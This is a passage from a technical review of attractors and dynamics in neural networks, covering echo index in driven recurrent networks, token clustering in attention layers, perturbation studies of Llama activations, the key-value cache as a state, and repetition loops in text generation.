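The plus signs go with the first input and the minus signs with the second. The first number has only one fixed point under each input, so the effect of its starting value soon fades. The second number, *x*₂, can keep depending on its starting value because it has two stable fixed points under each input. If the first input is repeated forever, these are near 0.91 and −0.75, with an unstable fixed point near −0.32 between them. If the second input is repeated forever, the stable points are near 0.75 and −0.91, and the unstable one is near 0.32.

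Once *x*₂ is above 0.54, neither input can bring it back below, and both maps shrink distances in that region. The same is true below −0.54. Ceni and colleagues prove a counterpart of Banach's theorem for such regions. If every permitted input keeps the states inside a closed, bounded, convex region, and shrinks distances there by at least a fixed proportion, then each input sequence has exactly one entire solution in the region. Every possible order of the two inputs therefore has one stable response above 0.54 and another below −0.54, and both keep moving as the input switches.

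A state that starts between the two regions can converge to either response. In a simulation with one random input sequence, a state that started at (0.1, −0.1) converged to the upper response, and one that started at (0.1, −0.2) converged to the lower. The border between the two basins was near *x*₂ = −0.1132 at the start of these runs, and it moves with the input. Two states that started 10⁻¹¹ apart, on opposite sides of the border, stayed close together for about 230 steps before they separated. The theorem guarantees at least two stable responses. An index of exactly 2 also requires that these two attract almost every starting state, and the evidence for that comes from simulations.

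Ceni and colleagues trained a larger network, with 500 neurons, to pass on one of two varying signals, depending on whether the last control pulse was "on" or "off". Pulses of each kind arrived about once every 100 steps. When they turned off the pulses and started the network from 100 random states, every run converged to one of two complicated moving trajectories. The network therefore stored the last instruction in which trajectory it followed, even though its state kept changing.

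### How strong input changes the number of responses

*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) reports that the number of responses a network has depends on the strength of its input. With weak input, the network has as many responses as it has attractors without input. Strong input reduces the number of responses to one. At intermediate strengths, the number also depends on the pattern of the input.

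Under weak input, the state keeps moving but stays close to the stable fixed point it would have without input. The map shrinks distances near that point, so a small push at each step can't drive the state away. Strong input can make different old states lead to almost the same new state. This happens when the input moves every neuron into the range where tanh is nearly flat. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at 3.

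For this to work, the strong input has to reach every neuron. Ceni and colleagues' proof excludes inputs that nearly cancel out in any neuron's weighted sum, since that neuron would then respond mainly to the previous state. It also assumes the input is strong at every step.

A network with one neuron shows all three regimes. Its update is *x* → tanh(1.01*x* + *wu*), where *u* varies randomly between −1 and 1 and *w* sets the strength. Without input, it has stable fixed points near 0.17 and −0.17. Ceni and colleagues calculated that both responses survive any input sequence as long as *w* is below about 0.0007, and ran the network at three strengths:

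| Strength *w* | Stable responses | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2 | Each run stays near one of the two original fixed points |
| 0.01 | 1 | All runs join one trajectory, which switches between the neighbourhoods of the two points |
| 0.05 | 1 | All runs join one trajectory, which wanders around zero |

At the middle strength, runs started from different states and given the same input show that the system has only one response. A long recording of a single run could suggest two attractors, because the state would linger in two places.

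Ashwin and Ceni studied how repetition affects a network with two inputs. The network has two stable fixed points under the first input and only one under the second. If the second input occurs about 30 times in a row, it moves all the states near the upper fixed point into the basin of the lower one, and the two groups of states merge. With shorter runs of the second input, the network may keep two separate responses, depending on how often the first input repeats in between.

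The echo index was estimated by starting 50 runs from different states, giving them the same random input and counting the clusters at the end. After 100 steps, the runs had often not yet merged. After 1,000 steps, some cases still appeared to have two responses instead of one because the long blocks that merge the runs had not occurred often enough. A clear boundary between one and two responses emerged after 2,000 steps. Short experiments can therefore overestimate the number of attractors.

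The echo index depends on the whole infinite input sequence, so in general no finite stretch of input can determine it. Ceni and colleagues prove that, for networks in which every neuron receives input, any bounded sequence matches some sequence with an echo index of 1 over an arbitrarily long finite stretch. The second sequence only needs strong input in the remote past and future.

### Fixed points under frozen input

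An older approach is to hold the input constant and look for fixed points. Constant input becomes part of the update map, like a prompt template that never changes, so the system is autonomous and the ordinary definitions apply. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a widely applicable version of this method for trained recurrent networks. Their networks run in continuous time, with d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*), and the method minimises

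*q*(*x*) = ½|*F*(*x*)|²

This quantity is half the squared speed of the state, so it is zero only at fixed points. Sussillo and Barak start the search from many states that the network visits during its task. The search finds unstable fixed points, which running the network until it stops would miss. It can also find slow points, where the state moves too slowly to change much during the task.

They first applied the method to a network of 1,000 neurons that had to remember three signs. Each of three inputs was usually zero but occasionally gave a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to keep the sign of the latest pulse. With the input set to zero, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of signs. Most of the others were saddles that attract states from all directions but one. Along that direction, states move away from the saddle toward different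 stable points. As the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed into the next basin of attraction. Setting the input to zero makes sense here because the pulses are brief and the network runs without input between them.

A second network, with 200 neurons, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Sussillo and Barak kept this input on while searching for fixed points and found one inside the path of each oscillation. These points did not exist without the input. They were unstable in two directions, so they were not attractors, and the network's state stayed far from them. They were still informative, because the rotation rate of the linearised dynamics around each point closely matched the frequency of the wave.

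Another network, with 100 neurons, had to report the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional surface of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. Drift along the surface was negligible during a trial of about 30 seconds, and the researchers had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to see where it led. For the task, the surface worked like a continuous set of attracting fixed points, although nearly all of its states were only metastable.

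Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of varying input for later work. The map 0.5*x* + *u* shows why their results don't carry over automatically. For a constant input *u* its fixed point is 2*u*, so the inputs 1, 3 and −2 have fixed points at 2, 6 and −4. Starting from 0, the state passes through 1, 3.5 and −0.25 instead, because each input changes before the state can reach its fixed point. If each input lasted ten steps, the distance to its fixed point would shrink by a factor of about 1,000 before the next change, and the fixed points would describe the run well. Ashwin and Ceni similarly find that the attractors and basins of each input's map describe a network's responses when each input repeats for long enough.

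When the input changes quickly, analyzing each frozen input can even give the wrong number of attractors. The network with one neuron has two stable fixed points without input, but only one response at a strength of 0.01. Ashwin and Ceni point out that combining maps can also create attractors that none of them has separately. For example, the maps tanh(2*x*) + 1 and tanh(2*x* − 2) each have a single fixed point, near 2 and −1 respectively, which is approached from every starting value. When the two maps alternate, beginning with the first, a start at 0.5 ends up alternating between about 1.96 and 0.96, while a start at −0.5 ends up alternating between about 0.04 and −0.96, so the alternating system has two stable responses. If each map acts three times before the switch, only one response remains.

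## Do the layers of a transformer pull activations towards attractors?

The layers do pull activations towards attractors in simplified models of attention, and theorems describe where those attractors lie. The evidence so far is weaker for trained language models. Their token vectors form clusters as they pass through the layers, and some disturbances seem to fade after a few layers, but either can happen without an attractor. An ordinary model also applies each layer only once.

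### Theorems about attention

Most of the theorems treat tokens as points on a sphere that attract one another. Geshkovski and colleagues showed in 2023 that tokens in such a model tend to cluster into identical vectors. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, recounts their result, which uses continuous depth, and analyses a version with separate layers:

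*x*ᵢ → (*x*ᵢ + η*V* Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ) / |*x*ᵢ + η*V* Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector of token *i*, *A*ᵢⱼ is token *i*'s attention to token *j*, *V* is a weight matrix called the value matrix, and η is the step size. Dividing by the length keeps every vector at length 1.

In an example with two tokens, η = 1, equal attention to both tokens and a value matrix that leaves vectors unchanged, each layer adds the average of the two vectors to each of them and rescales the results. If the vectors start 120 degrees apart, the angle between them falls to about 82 degrees after one layer, and then to 47, 24 and 12 degrees over the next three. Real attention gives more weight to similar tokens, which slows the convergence at first because each token attends mostly to itself.

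The two tokens meet halfway between their starting directions, so a different pair would meet somewhere else. Every state in which all tokens are equal is a fixed point. No single fixed point attracts all the states near it, but the set as a whole attracts all nearby states.

Other value matrices turn the tokens towards a particular direction. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Once the token vectors match, each layer multiplies their component along an eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue and the 1 comes from adding the old vector. The component with the largest factor makes up a growing share of the vector, so over many layers the tokens turn towards the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, called the principal eigenvector, or towards its opposite. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue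 of larger size dominates only if η is large, because the 1 partly cancels ηλ.

Altafini proves that these two states, in which all tokens point along the principal eigenvector or all point the opposite way, are asymptotically stable fixed points. If attention is uniform, almost every starting state ends at one of them, but with real attention the proof covers only starting states close enough to one of them.

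Tokens can also split between two opposite points, and with a single attention head such a split can be stable. In one of Altafini's simulations, with ten tokens in three dimensions, a split state recovered from a very small push, but after a slightly larger one the two tokens on one side joined the other eight. His other simulations of stable splits had equally small basins of attraction.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

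- All layers have the same weights, so the system is autonomous.
- The number of layers goes to infinity.
- The layers have no MLP, the network that processes each token's vector separately.
- Every token attends to every other token, whereas GPT-style models hide later tokens from earlier ones.
- Rescaling to length 1 replaces the usual normalisation, which has learned parameters.
- The value matrix is symmetric or has some other special form.
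- The starting vectors are arbitrary and don't come from a prompt.

Many earlier analyses also assume a single attention head. Altafini extends the local stability result to several heads by replacing *V* with a combined matrix.

### Testing the theorems on ALBERT

Few language models meet even the first assumption. ALBERT, a relative of the text encoder BERT, does because it repeats the same layer. In 1,000 simulations, Altafini ran ten tokens through the 24 layers of ALBERT-large, using its attention weights but leaving out the MLP. The tokens quickly became almost identical, but they hadn't fully aligned with the principal eigenvector by the last layer.

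The two processes differ in speed because of the eigenvalues of ALBERT-large's combined matrix, the two most positive of which are 2.07 and 1.96. With η = 1, the differences between tokens near the fixed point shrink by a factor of about 3 at each layer. But the component along the second eigenvector shrinks by only about 3.5% per layer relative to the component along the first, so after 24 layers the ratio between them is still 42% of its initial value. Agreement among tokens therefore doesn't show that they have reached the attractor.

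Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, examined four sizes of ALBERT, again without the MLP. In ALBERT-base, extending the pass from 12 layers to 60 usually aligned the tokens with the principal eigenvector. In ALBERT-xlarge, the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, 1.55 ± 0.06i, so the tokens have no single direction to approach. They come together and then keep rotating as a group within a plane. At η = 1, these eigenvalues give a full rotation about every 270 layers, many more than the model has.

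They then studied nine models from the BERT, GPT-2 and GPTNeo families, in which every layer has its own weights. In nearly every layer, a token was more likely than not to turn towards the principal eigenvector of that layer's matrix. The alignment stayed weak and did not grow with depth, because the next layer's eigenvector usually pointed in a different direction. Multiplying the layers' matrices together did not reveal a common direction either. The tokens behave like the state in the earlier example of alternating maps, which never settled at the fixed point of either map.

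The comparison still leaves out the MLPs, the input embeddings and the original normalisation. When Li and Altafini restored them, every measure of alignment got worse. They report that the tokens still converged, but to a different direction.

### Relaxing the assumptions

If all token vectors were the same after the final layer, a language model would make the same prediction at every position. Other theoretical work suggests several ways a model can avoid this.

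*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies very deep transformers whose value matrices still have their random initial values. This randomness acts as noise shared by all the tokens, and it prevents the collapse to a single cluster that models with deterministic weights predict. With only two tokens, opposite positions become attracting with positive probability.

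Training can also affect whether tokens stay clustered. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) describes the tokens as a distribution that attention tends to concentrate, and trains only a simple MLP. The tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle layers and can leave the clusters near the end. A single training step is enough for them to escape. A measurement in the middle layers of such a model could therefore suggest an attractor that the tokens later leave.

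In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026), broad attention makes the tokens alike, while sufficiently sharp attention produces many small clusters. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a token to a ball on a hill. The ball rolls to one of two stable points if the hill stands still, but it can become trapped between them, in a metastable or oscillating state, if the summit moves fast enough.

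### Do trained models have metastable clusters?

The theory of Geshkovski and colleagues also predicts how tokens converge when attention is sharp. They quickly form a few clusters, which then merge slowly, one pair at a time. Between mergers the clusters are metastable, lasting for many layers. *Part 1*, the first post in a series about this theory on the forum LessWrong, tests these predictions on seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base, ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge. The prompts include English prose, source code and mathematical notation.

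Three predictions held and two failed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens form clusters | Held in every model and for every real prompt |
| Clusters persist over a run of layers | Held |
| Clusters form quickly and merge slowly | Held above a certain depth, though the measured ratios are provisional |
| An energy that measures attraction between tokens always rises | Failed in every model, for every prompt and at every attention sharpness tested |
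| Models with longer vectors collapse faster | Failed in the one pair of models compared |

An untrained copy of ALBERT-base did not form the clusters, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

The main measure of clustering is the share of token pairs whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This share reaches about 1 in ALBERT-base and 0.87 to 0.97 in GPT-2 small on long prompts. Like any measure of angle, it would also rise if the layers added the same large vector to every token. This is less of a problem for the evidence that clusters persist, because one of the measures used there subtracts the average vector first. But that measure would also stay high if a run of layers changed the vectors very little, even if nothing pulled them towards the cluster. One could test whether there is such a pull by moving a token's vector away from its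 cluster and seeing whether it returns.

The failed energy prediction is a problem for the theory's explanation of clustering. In the simplified model, every layer increases the energy, so the system can't return to an earlier state, which rules out cycles. But the energy fell at some point in all the trained models, so their layers must sometimes push tokens apart. A value matrix with negative or complex eigenvalues can do this.

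The prediction about speed failed in a comparison of ALBERT-base, which uses vectors of 768 numbers, and ALBERT-xlarge, which uses 2,048. Collapse was slower in the larger model. *Part 1* attributes this to the value matrices, and Li and Altafini's eigenvalues are consistent with that explanation. In their simplified model, with η = 1, when tokens are close to agreement, the differences between them shrink by a factor of about 4.9 per layer for ALBERT-base and 2.5 for ALBERT-xlarge.

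Even a factor of 2.5 per layer would bring tokens together within a few dozen layers. Yet in *Part 1*, fewer than about 30% of the token pairs in the full ALBERT-xlarge had a similarity above 0.9 after 48 repetitions. Li and Altafini found that the tokens soon came together without the MLP, and report that they still did with the MLP restored. The two accounts conflict for this model, perhaps because the inputs or measurements differed.

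### Does a disturbed residual stream recover?

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) changed Llama 3.1 8B's activations partway through a forward pass to see whether they would return to their usual path. They recorded the last token's vector twice in each of the 32 layers, which gives 64 "sublayers". They report "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers".

To choose the changes, they found the two directions in which the vectors varied most across layers and texts. They then gave the model a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They replaced the activations at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with points from a grid, typically 10 by 10, in the plane of those two directions. They then plotted the movement over the next 12 sublayers.

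Runs disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 ended closer to the undisturbed run, and varied less, than those disturbed at layers 0 and 31. Fernando and Guitchounts give no figures for the distances or the rate of recovery. In their abstract and discussion, they locate the effect in the lower layers, but their results suggest it is stronger in the middle ones.

The poor recovery at layer 31 is not surprising, because almost no computation remains after it if layers are numbered from 0. The replacement also erases everything specific to the prompt in 4,094 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, and a return to the usual path within the plane doesn't show that this information came back. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large changes may not reflect how the model responds to subtle ones, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text.

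Even if the recovery is real, contraction would be enough to explain it. If each of the 12 sublayers halved the distance between the two runs, the disturbance would shrink by a factor of about 4,000, whether or not the undisturbed path reached a fixed point. If the experiment replaced only the last token's vector, the earlier tokens would also have supplied the same input through attention in both runs.

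Contraction can't be equally strong in every direction, because the model must preserve differences between prompts that need different answers. A fuller test would measure which differences shrink and by how much. Studies of chaos in language models approach this question using the layers' Jacobians.

Fernando and Guitchounts also claim that individual coordinates of the residual stream trace "unstable periodic orbits". They plotted each coordinate against its rate of change from one sublayer to the next and counted how often the curve turned. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers.

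But any quantity that goes up and down, including a random walk, tends to turn clockwise in such a plot, because it moves right when its rate of change is positive and left when the rate is negative. If a random walk's steps are independent and normally distributed, and the rate at each point is the average of the steps before and after it, the curve turns by an average of about 64 degrees per step. Over 64 points, that is about 11 full turns, close to the number observed. Shuffling removes the turns by separating each value from the changes around it, so comparing the original values with shuffled ones doesn't distinguish a periodic orbit from a random walk.

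Many of the curves spiralled outwards instead of closing. Even a closed curve would not establish a periodic orbit, because a single coordinate captures only part of the activation and the layers apply different rules.

### Concept attractors

The most explicit attractor claim about layers comes from Chytas and Singh, who base it on the theory of iterated function systems. Such a system is a finite set of contractive maps. At each step, all the maps act on a set of points, and the union of the results becomes the next set. For example, the maps *x*/3 and *x*/3 + 2/3 turn the interval from 0 to 1 into two intervals a third as long, then into four a ninth as long, and so on. The limit is a fractal called the Cantor set, which the two maps together send onto itself. Every non-empty, closed and bounded starting set leads to the same limit.

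If transformer layers were an iterated function system, each layer would have to be contractive and the same collection of maps would have to act repeatedly. A forward pass applies each layer only once, in a fixed order. Chytas and Singh present the theory as an explanation in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call it a hypothesis and "at worst, plausible".

The contractive map that they fit to each concept only has to reproduce the overall change between layer 0 and the layer where the prompts gather. They also fit the number of times to apply the map, which needn't match the number of layers, and the fit doesn't constrain what happens in between. For example, if one layer doubled all distances and the next divided them by eight, the overall effect would be the same as halving them twice. The fitted map would be contractive even though the first layer was not.

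The same issue arises in Koopman analysis, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear operator that acts on functions of the state. When researchers estimate a separate operator for each layer, each operator describes a single step. Fitting one operator to a whole topic and applying it at every layer requires them to assume that the update rule doesn't change with depth. The long-run behaviour of that operator is a property of the fitted model. It can support a claim about the network only if the operator predicts the change at each layer, including layers not used to fit it.

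The average vectors that Chytas and Singh use in practice as attractors carry information about their concepts. When they convert the average for Harry Potter into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens include "wizard", "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. For *The Lord of the Rings* they include "Auckland", which wasn't in the prompts.

The number of averages a concept needs depends on the data. English examples form two clusters when they come from two datasets with different styles. Arithmetic problems separate by the number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, and then by the values involved. Chytas and Singh compare this nesting to a fractal, but say they can't confirm it with the usual analytical tools. Ordinary subcategories would also produce nested clusters, because examples that share more features tend to have more similar vectors.

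Their method for blocking topics is useful with or without the theory. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has learned facts about fictional authors and must stop revealing some of them. For each author to be forgotten, the method averages the layer-24 vectors from examples about that author. When the vector for a new answer is similar enough to the average, the method replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. It needs no training and no examples of what the model should remember.

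The table compares it with the unmodified model and two other methods when the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The first number in each cell is the model's usefulness on other questions (higher is better). The second is the overlap between its answers and the facts it should withhold (lower is better).

| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 |
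| Gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the facts | 60.24 / 43.61 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ECO, which needs training and examples to retain | 62.57 / 3.32 | 62.57 / 7.62 | 62.35 / 6.94 |
| Chytas and Singh | 62.67 / 0.48 | 61.20 / 10.33 | 61.34 / 19.54 |

The method does best on the smallest set, and ECO does better on the two larger ones. These are good results for a method without training, but they only require that vectors about one author lie close together and apart from the rest. A detector based on averages would work equally well if those vectors had started in separate clusters and no layer had moved them.

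### One attention step and the Hopfield network

Another argument for attractors starts from the formula for attention. A modern Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores patterns as vectors and retrieves one of them from a partial or noisy version. If the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix *X* and the current state is ξ, the update is

ξ → *X* softmax(β*X*ᵀξ)

The Hopfield network compares its state with each stored pattern, converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patterns. The parameter β sets how strongly the best match dominates. An attention head does the same with a token's query in place of the state, except that it uses one set of vectors (keys) for the comparison and another (values) for the average. Under suitable conditions, repeated Hopfield updates converge to a state near a stored pattern, but this does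 not by itself show that attention does too.

One update is not enough to tell where repeated updates would lead. Store the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let *d* be the first number in the state minus the second. A state at the first pattern has *d* = 1, and one halfway between the patterns has *d* = 0. The update for this difference is *d* → tanh(β*d*/2). The following runs all start at 0.2, slightly nearer the first pattern:

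| β | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the network has only one fixed point, the average of the two patterns, and retrieves neither. At β = 4, it approaches a state near the first pattern, but one update leaves it closer to the midpoint. At β = 20, one update is almost enough to retrieve the first pattern. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the match between attention and a Hopfield update doesn't show which case applies.

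A transformer also doesn't repeat the update as a Hopfield network does. It adds the result to the residual stream, passes it through an MLP and moves on to a layer with different weights. By then the vectors of the other tokens, which serve as the stored patterns, may have changed too. An attention step that picks out a single earlier token almost perfectly, as at β = 20, has only performed a lookup, and whether the state would stay near that token's vector depends on the following layers.

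### Transformers that repeat one block

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so the repeated passes can form an autonomous system with true fixed points. ALBERT is the simplest case, since its block is a single layer. The block repeats a finite number of times in normal use, but researchers can add repetitions to see where the activations end up.

How much information a fixed point holds about the prompt depends on how the prompt enters the model. In ALBERT, the prompt sets only the starting state. Altafini's simplified version has two main attractors, at opposite ends of one line. After enough repetitions, the only information left about the prompt would be which end the tokens had reached, except in the rare split states. The theorem's attractor is therefore a poor model of a useful answer, and ALBERT has to stop before reaching it.

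A looped model can avoid this by adding the prompt's vectors again at every repetition. The prompt then acts as a constant input, like *u* in the map 0.5*x* + *u*, so different prompts can have different fixed points.

To find such a fixed point, one has to check whether all the tokens' vectors stop changing as the block repeats. ALBERT-base's tokens end up almost identical to one another in *Part 1*, but similarity at one depth isn't enough, because identical tokens can keep moving together, as they do in Li and Altafini's simplified ALBERT-xlarge. To test whether the point attracts, one would then disturb the vectors slightly and repeat the block until they return or settle elsewhere.

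## When does text generation run on its own, and when is it driven from outside?

Text generation runs on its own from the end of one outside message to the start of the next. During that time, every new token comes from the model and its sampler, so the system is a closed loop. While the model reads a prompt, a document or a tool result, the tokens come from elsewhere and the system is driven from outside.

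After "The capital of France is", a model computes the same scores for possible next tokens whether it is generating text or reading a finished one. In generation, the sampler uses the scores to pick the next token. When the model reads a finished text, the program feeds in the text's next token regardless of the scores. Researchers use this method, called teacher forcing, to train models and to measure their internal vectors on existing documents.

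Results from teacher forcing don't always carry over to generation. If the model's most probable next word is "Lyon" but the document says "Paris", the next step starts from "Paris", so the mistake has no effect. In generation, "Lyon" would stay in the context and influence everything after it. Farid treats this compounding of early errors, known as exposure bias, as a property of the closed loop.

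Chats and agents switch back and forth between reading and generating:

| Activity | Source of the next token | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a supplied text | The text | Driven at every step |
| Generating without interruption | The sampler | Closed loop |
| Generating with messages or tool results | The sampler, with outside text from time to time | Driven at intervals |

A theorem about the closed loop covers each uninterrupted stretch of a chat, but it can't predict the next message.

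### The key-value cache as a state

The same state works for all three activities. Pakniyat proves that the key-value cache together with the incoming token is enough to determine what the model does next:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = φ(*X*ₙ, *w*) and *z* = η(*X*ₙ, *w*)

*X*ₙ is the cache for the first *n* tokens, *w* is the incoming token, and *z* is the list of scores for the token after *w*. The function φ adds *w* to the cache, and η computes the scores.

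The proof relies on the attention mask, which keeps the vectors, keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged at every layer when *w* is added. To process *w*, the model looks up its starting vector, compares it with the first layer's cached keys and takes a weighted average of the cached values. The rest of the layer works on *w* alone. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output and its own part of the cache, so the model needs nothing from the past except the cache to compute the scores.

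In GPT-2 small, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache, since each of the 12 layers stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each. The cache for the four tokens of "The capital of France" has 73,728 numbers. Together with the incoming token "is", it determines the scores for the next token. The text takes far less space than the cache and is an equally complete state, because the model can compute the cache from it. Neither the text nor the cache records whether a person or the model supplied each token.

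The newest token's hidden vector is not a state, as the prompts about France and Spain showed. The last layer's output is the clearest case. It determines the scores for the next token but has no further effect once the sampler has picked that token, because each layer computes its keys and values from its input, not its output. Two texts might produce nearly the same last-layer vector because "the" is the likely next word in both, and then continue differently because their caches differ. Even if every text gave a slightly different vector, so that the vector identified the text in principle, one would have to reconstruct the text from the vector to predict how it continues.

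A sampler can also have a memory, for example when it penalises words that the text already contains. If it uses text from before the start of the model's context, the state must include that text too.

### Two results for a limited context

Pakniyat proves two results about generation in which the program drops the oldest token whenever the text exceeds the length limit, which makes the number of possible contexts finite.

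Sampling forms a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, because the model computes its probabilities from the current context with fixed weights. The probabilities of moving from each context to each other context form a huge matrix in which every row adds up to 1. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries, there is at least one stationary distribution, a probability distribution over contexts that stays the same after a step.

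Second, greedy decoding must eventually repeat if it always breaks ties the same way. If there are *N* possible contexts, a run of *N* + 1 contexts must include at least one of them twice. The next context depends only on the present one, so everything that followed the first occurrence also follows the second, and the run cycles from then on.

A language with two tokens, A and B, and a context of two tokens is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that greedy decoding follows these rules:

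| Context | Next token | New context |
|---|---|---|
| AA | B | AB |
| AB | A | BA |
| BA | B | AB |
| BB | A | BA |

Text that starts with AA runs AABABAB…, and its contexts are AA, AB, BA, AB, BA and so on. AB and BA form an orbit of period 2. Text that starts with BB reaches the same orbit after one step, so all four contexts belong to the orbit's basin.

The stationary distribution here gives AB and BA a probability of one half each. Each step turns AB into BA and BA into AB, so the distribution stays the same even though any single run alternates forever. A stationary distribution therefore doesn't imply that the text settles. If the sampler follows the table with probability 0.9 and otherwise writes the other letter, the long-run probabilities are 45% each for AB and BA and 5% each for AA and BB. Runs then occasionally leave the alternation and return to it.

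Ordinary sampling from the full vocabulary gives every token some chance at every step, so any full context can follow any other after enough tokens. If generation never stops, there is only one stationary distribution, and every prompt eventually leads to it, though this could take an extremely long time. Samplers that exclude unlikely tokens can create separate groups of contexts that a run can't leave once it enters one.

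In the two-letter language, if someone inserts an extra B from outside after AB, the context becomes BB, and the greedy rules return the text to the alternation, shifted by one step. Under a rule that always copies the latest letter, AA and BB are both fixed points, so inserting a B after AA changes the text from endless As to endless Bs. An interruption can permanently change the kind of text that follows only if the closed loop has more than one attractor.

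### Why the theorem does not explain real loops

GPT-2 small has 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, possible full contexts. The theorem allows a greedy run to continue for roughly that many steps before it repeats. A computer that had generated a thousand tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10²⁰ tokens by now.

One can't improve much on this limit without knowing more about the model. In the two-letter language, suppose B follows AA and AB, and A follows BB and BA. The text then runs AABBAABB… and passes through all four contexts before it repeats. If GPT-2's next token were a random function of the full context, the first repeated context would typically come after about 10²⁴⁰⁷ tokens.

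Pakniyat calls greedy looping "a direct consequence" of deterministic rules on a finite set of states. That accounts for the eventual repetition in his theorem, but it doesn't explain why real loops often appear within a few hundred tokens.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for the loops. The first is repetition in the training text, since models trained on more repetitive text also repeat themselves more. The second is the trained network, particularly its induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. These explanations are compatible, because repetitive training text also affects whether induction heads form. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) adds that a model may fall back on repetition when it is uncertain how to continue, and that smaller models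 do so more often.

The theorem also assumes that generation never ends. In practice, a greedy run may produce a stop token before it repeats. With ordinary sampling, the stop token always has some chance of being chosen, so every run ends eventually, and the only stationary distribution puts all its probability on the finished state.

Furthermore, if a program stops at the limit instead of dropping old text, the context only ever grows and so never repeats.

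Whether the last 1,024 tokens are a complete state also depends on how the program drops old text. Pakniyat's version recomputes everything from those tokens. A faster program might delete the oldest entries from the cache and keep the rest. But the model computed the remaining entries while the deleted tokens were still visible, so those entries contain information from the deleted text. Two runs with the same last 1,024 tokens could then give different scores.

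### In what sense a loop is a periodic orbit

To measure real loops, Farid gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open research model, 40 short sentence openings each and greedily decoded 320 tokens from each opening. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, meaning that the text ended with the same stretch three times in a row. GPT-2's loops were 4 to 53 tokens long, with a median of 23. One repeated the sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power."

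None of the GPT-2 runs reached the 1,024-token limit, so only the recent tokens repeated exactly, not the state.

The hidden vectors nearly repeated. For each token in a loop, Farid measured the distance between the final vector and the one from a full cycle earlier, then divided it by the typical vector length. GPT-2's median started at 0.51 and had dropped to 0.013 by the twelfth cycle, while Pythia's started at only 0.060 and dropped to 0.008. In later cycles the median stayed near 0.01 in both models, and Farid attributes this remaining drift to the growing context.

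He therefore calls the closed-loop map non-autonomous. This is correct if the map acts only on the newest vector, but not if the state is the whole text.

A loop becomes an exact periodic orbit once it fills the context. Suppose GPT-2 repeats the ten-token sentence above until the last 1,034 tokens contain nothing else. Its context is then identical to the one ten steps earlier, so greedy decoding must continue the loop forever. Before that point, each cycle begins from a slightly different context, and the model could still leave the loop.

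Farid's measurements suggest that a loop gets harder to leave with each cycle. At every step he measured the gap between the score of the loop's next token and that of the highest-scoring alternative, and he recorded the smallest gap in each cycle. In GPT-2 the median of these smallest gaps rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature *T*, an alternative that scores Δ lower than the loop token is e^(−Δ/*T*) times as probable. At temperature 1, the highest-scoring alternative is therefore 70% as probable as the loop token at a gap of 0.36, but only about 3% as probable at a gap of 3.63.

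This makes a loop robust against small changes in the scores, but it doesn't show that the text would return to the loop after a different token. Farid's attempts to break loops give some indirect evidence. He sampled at temperature 0.3 and raised the temperature whenever a loop began. This reduced the share of runs that ended in an exact loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive by a broader measure. Raising the temperature temporarily changes the update rule but leaves the repeated text in the state.

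### Loops under random sampling

When the sampler is random, a loop may be permanent or may eventually end. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) distinguish these cases by calculating the chance that a loop survives. As long as a loop continues, its text is known in advance, so this chance is the product of the token probabilities at each step. For example, a loop of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has about a 90% chance of surviving one more cycle and a 37% chance of surviving ten.

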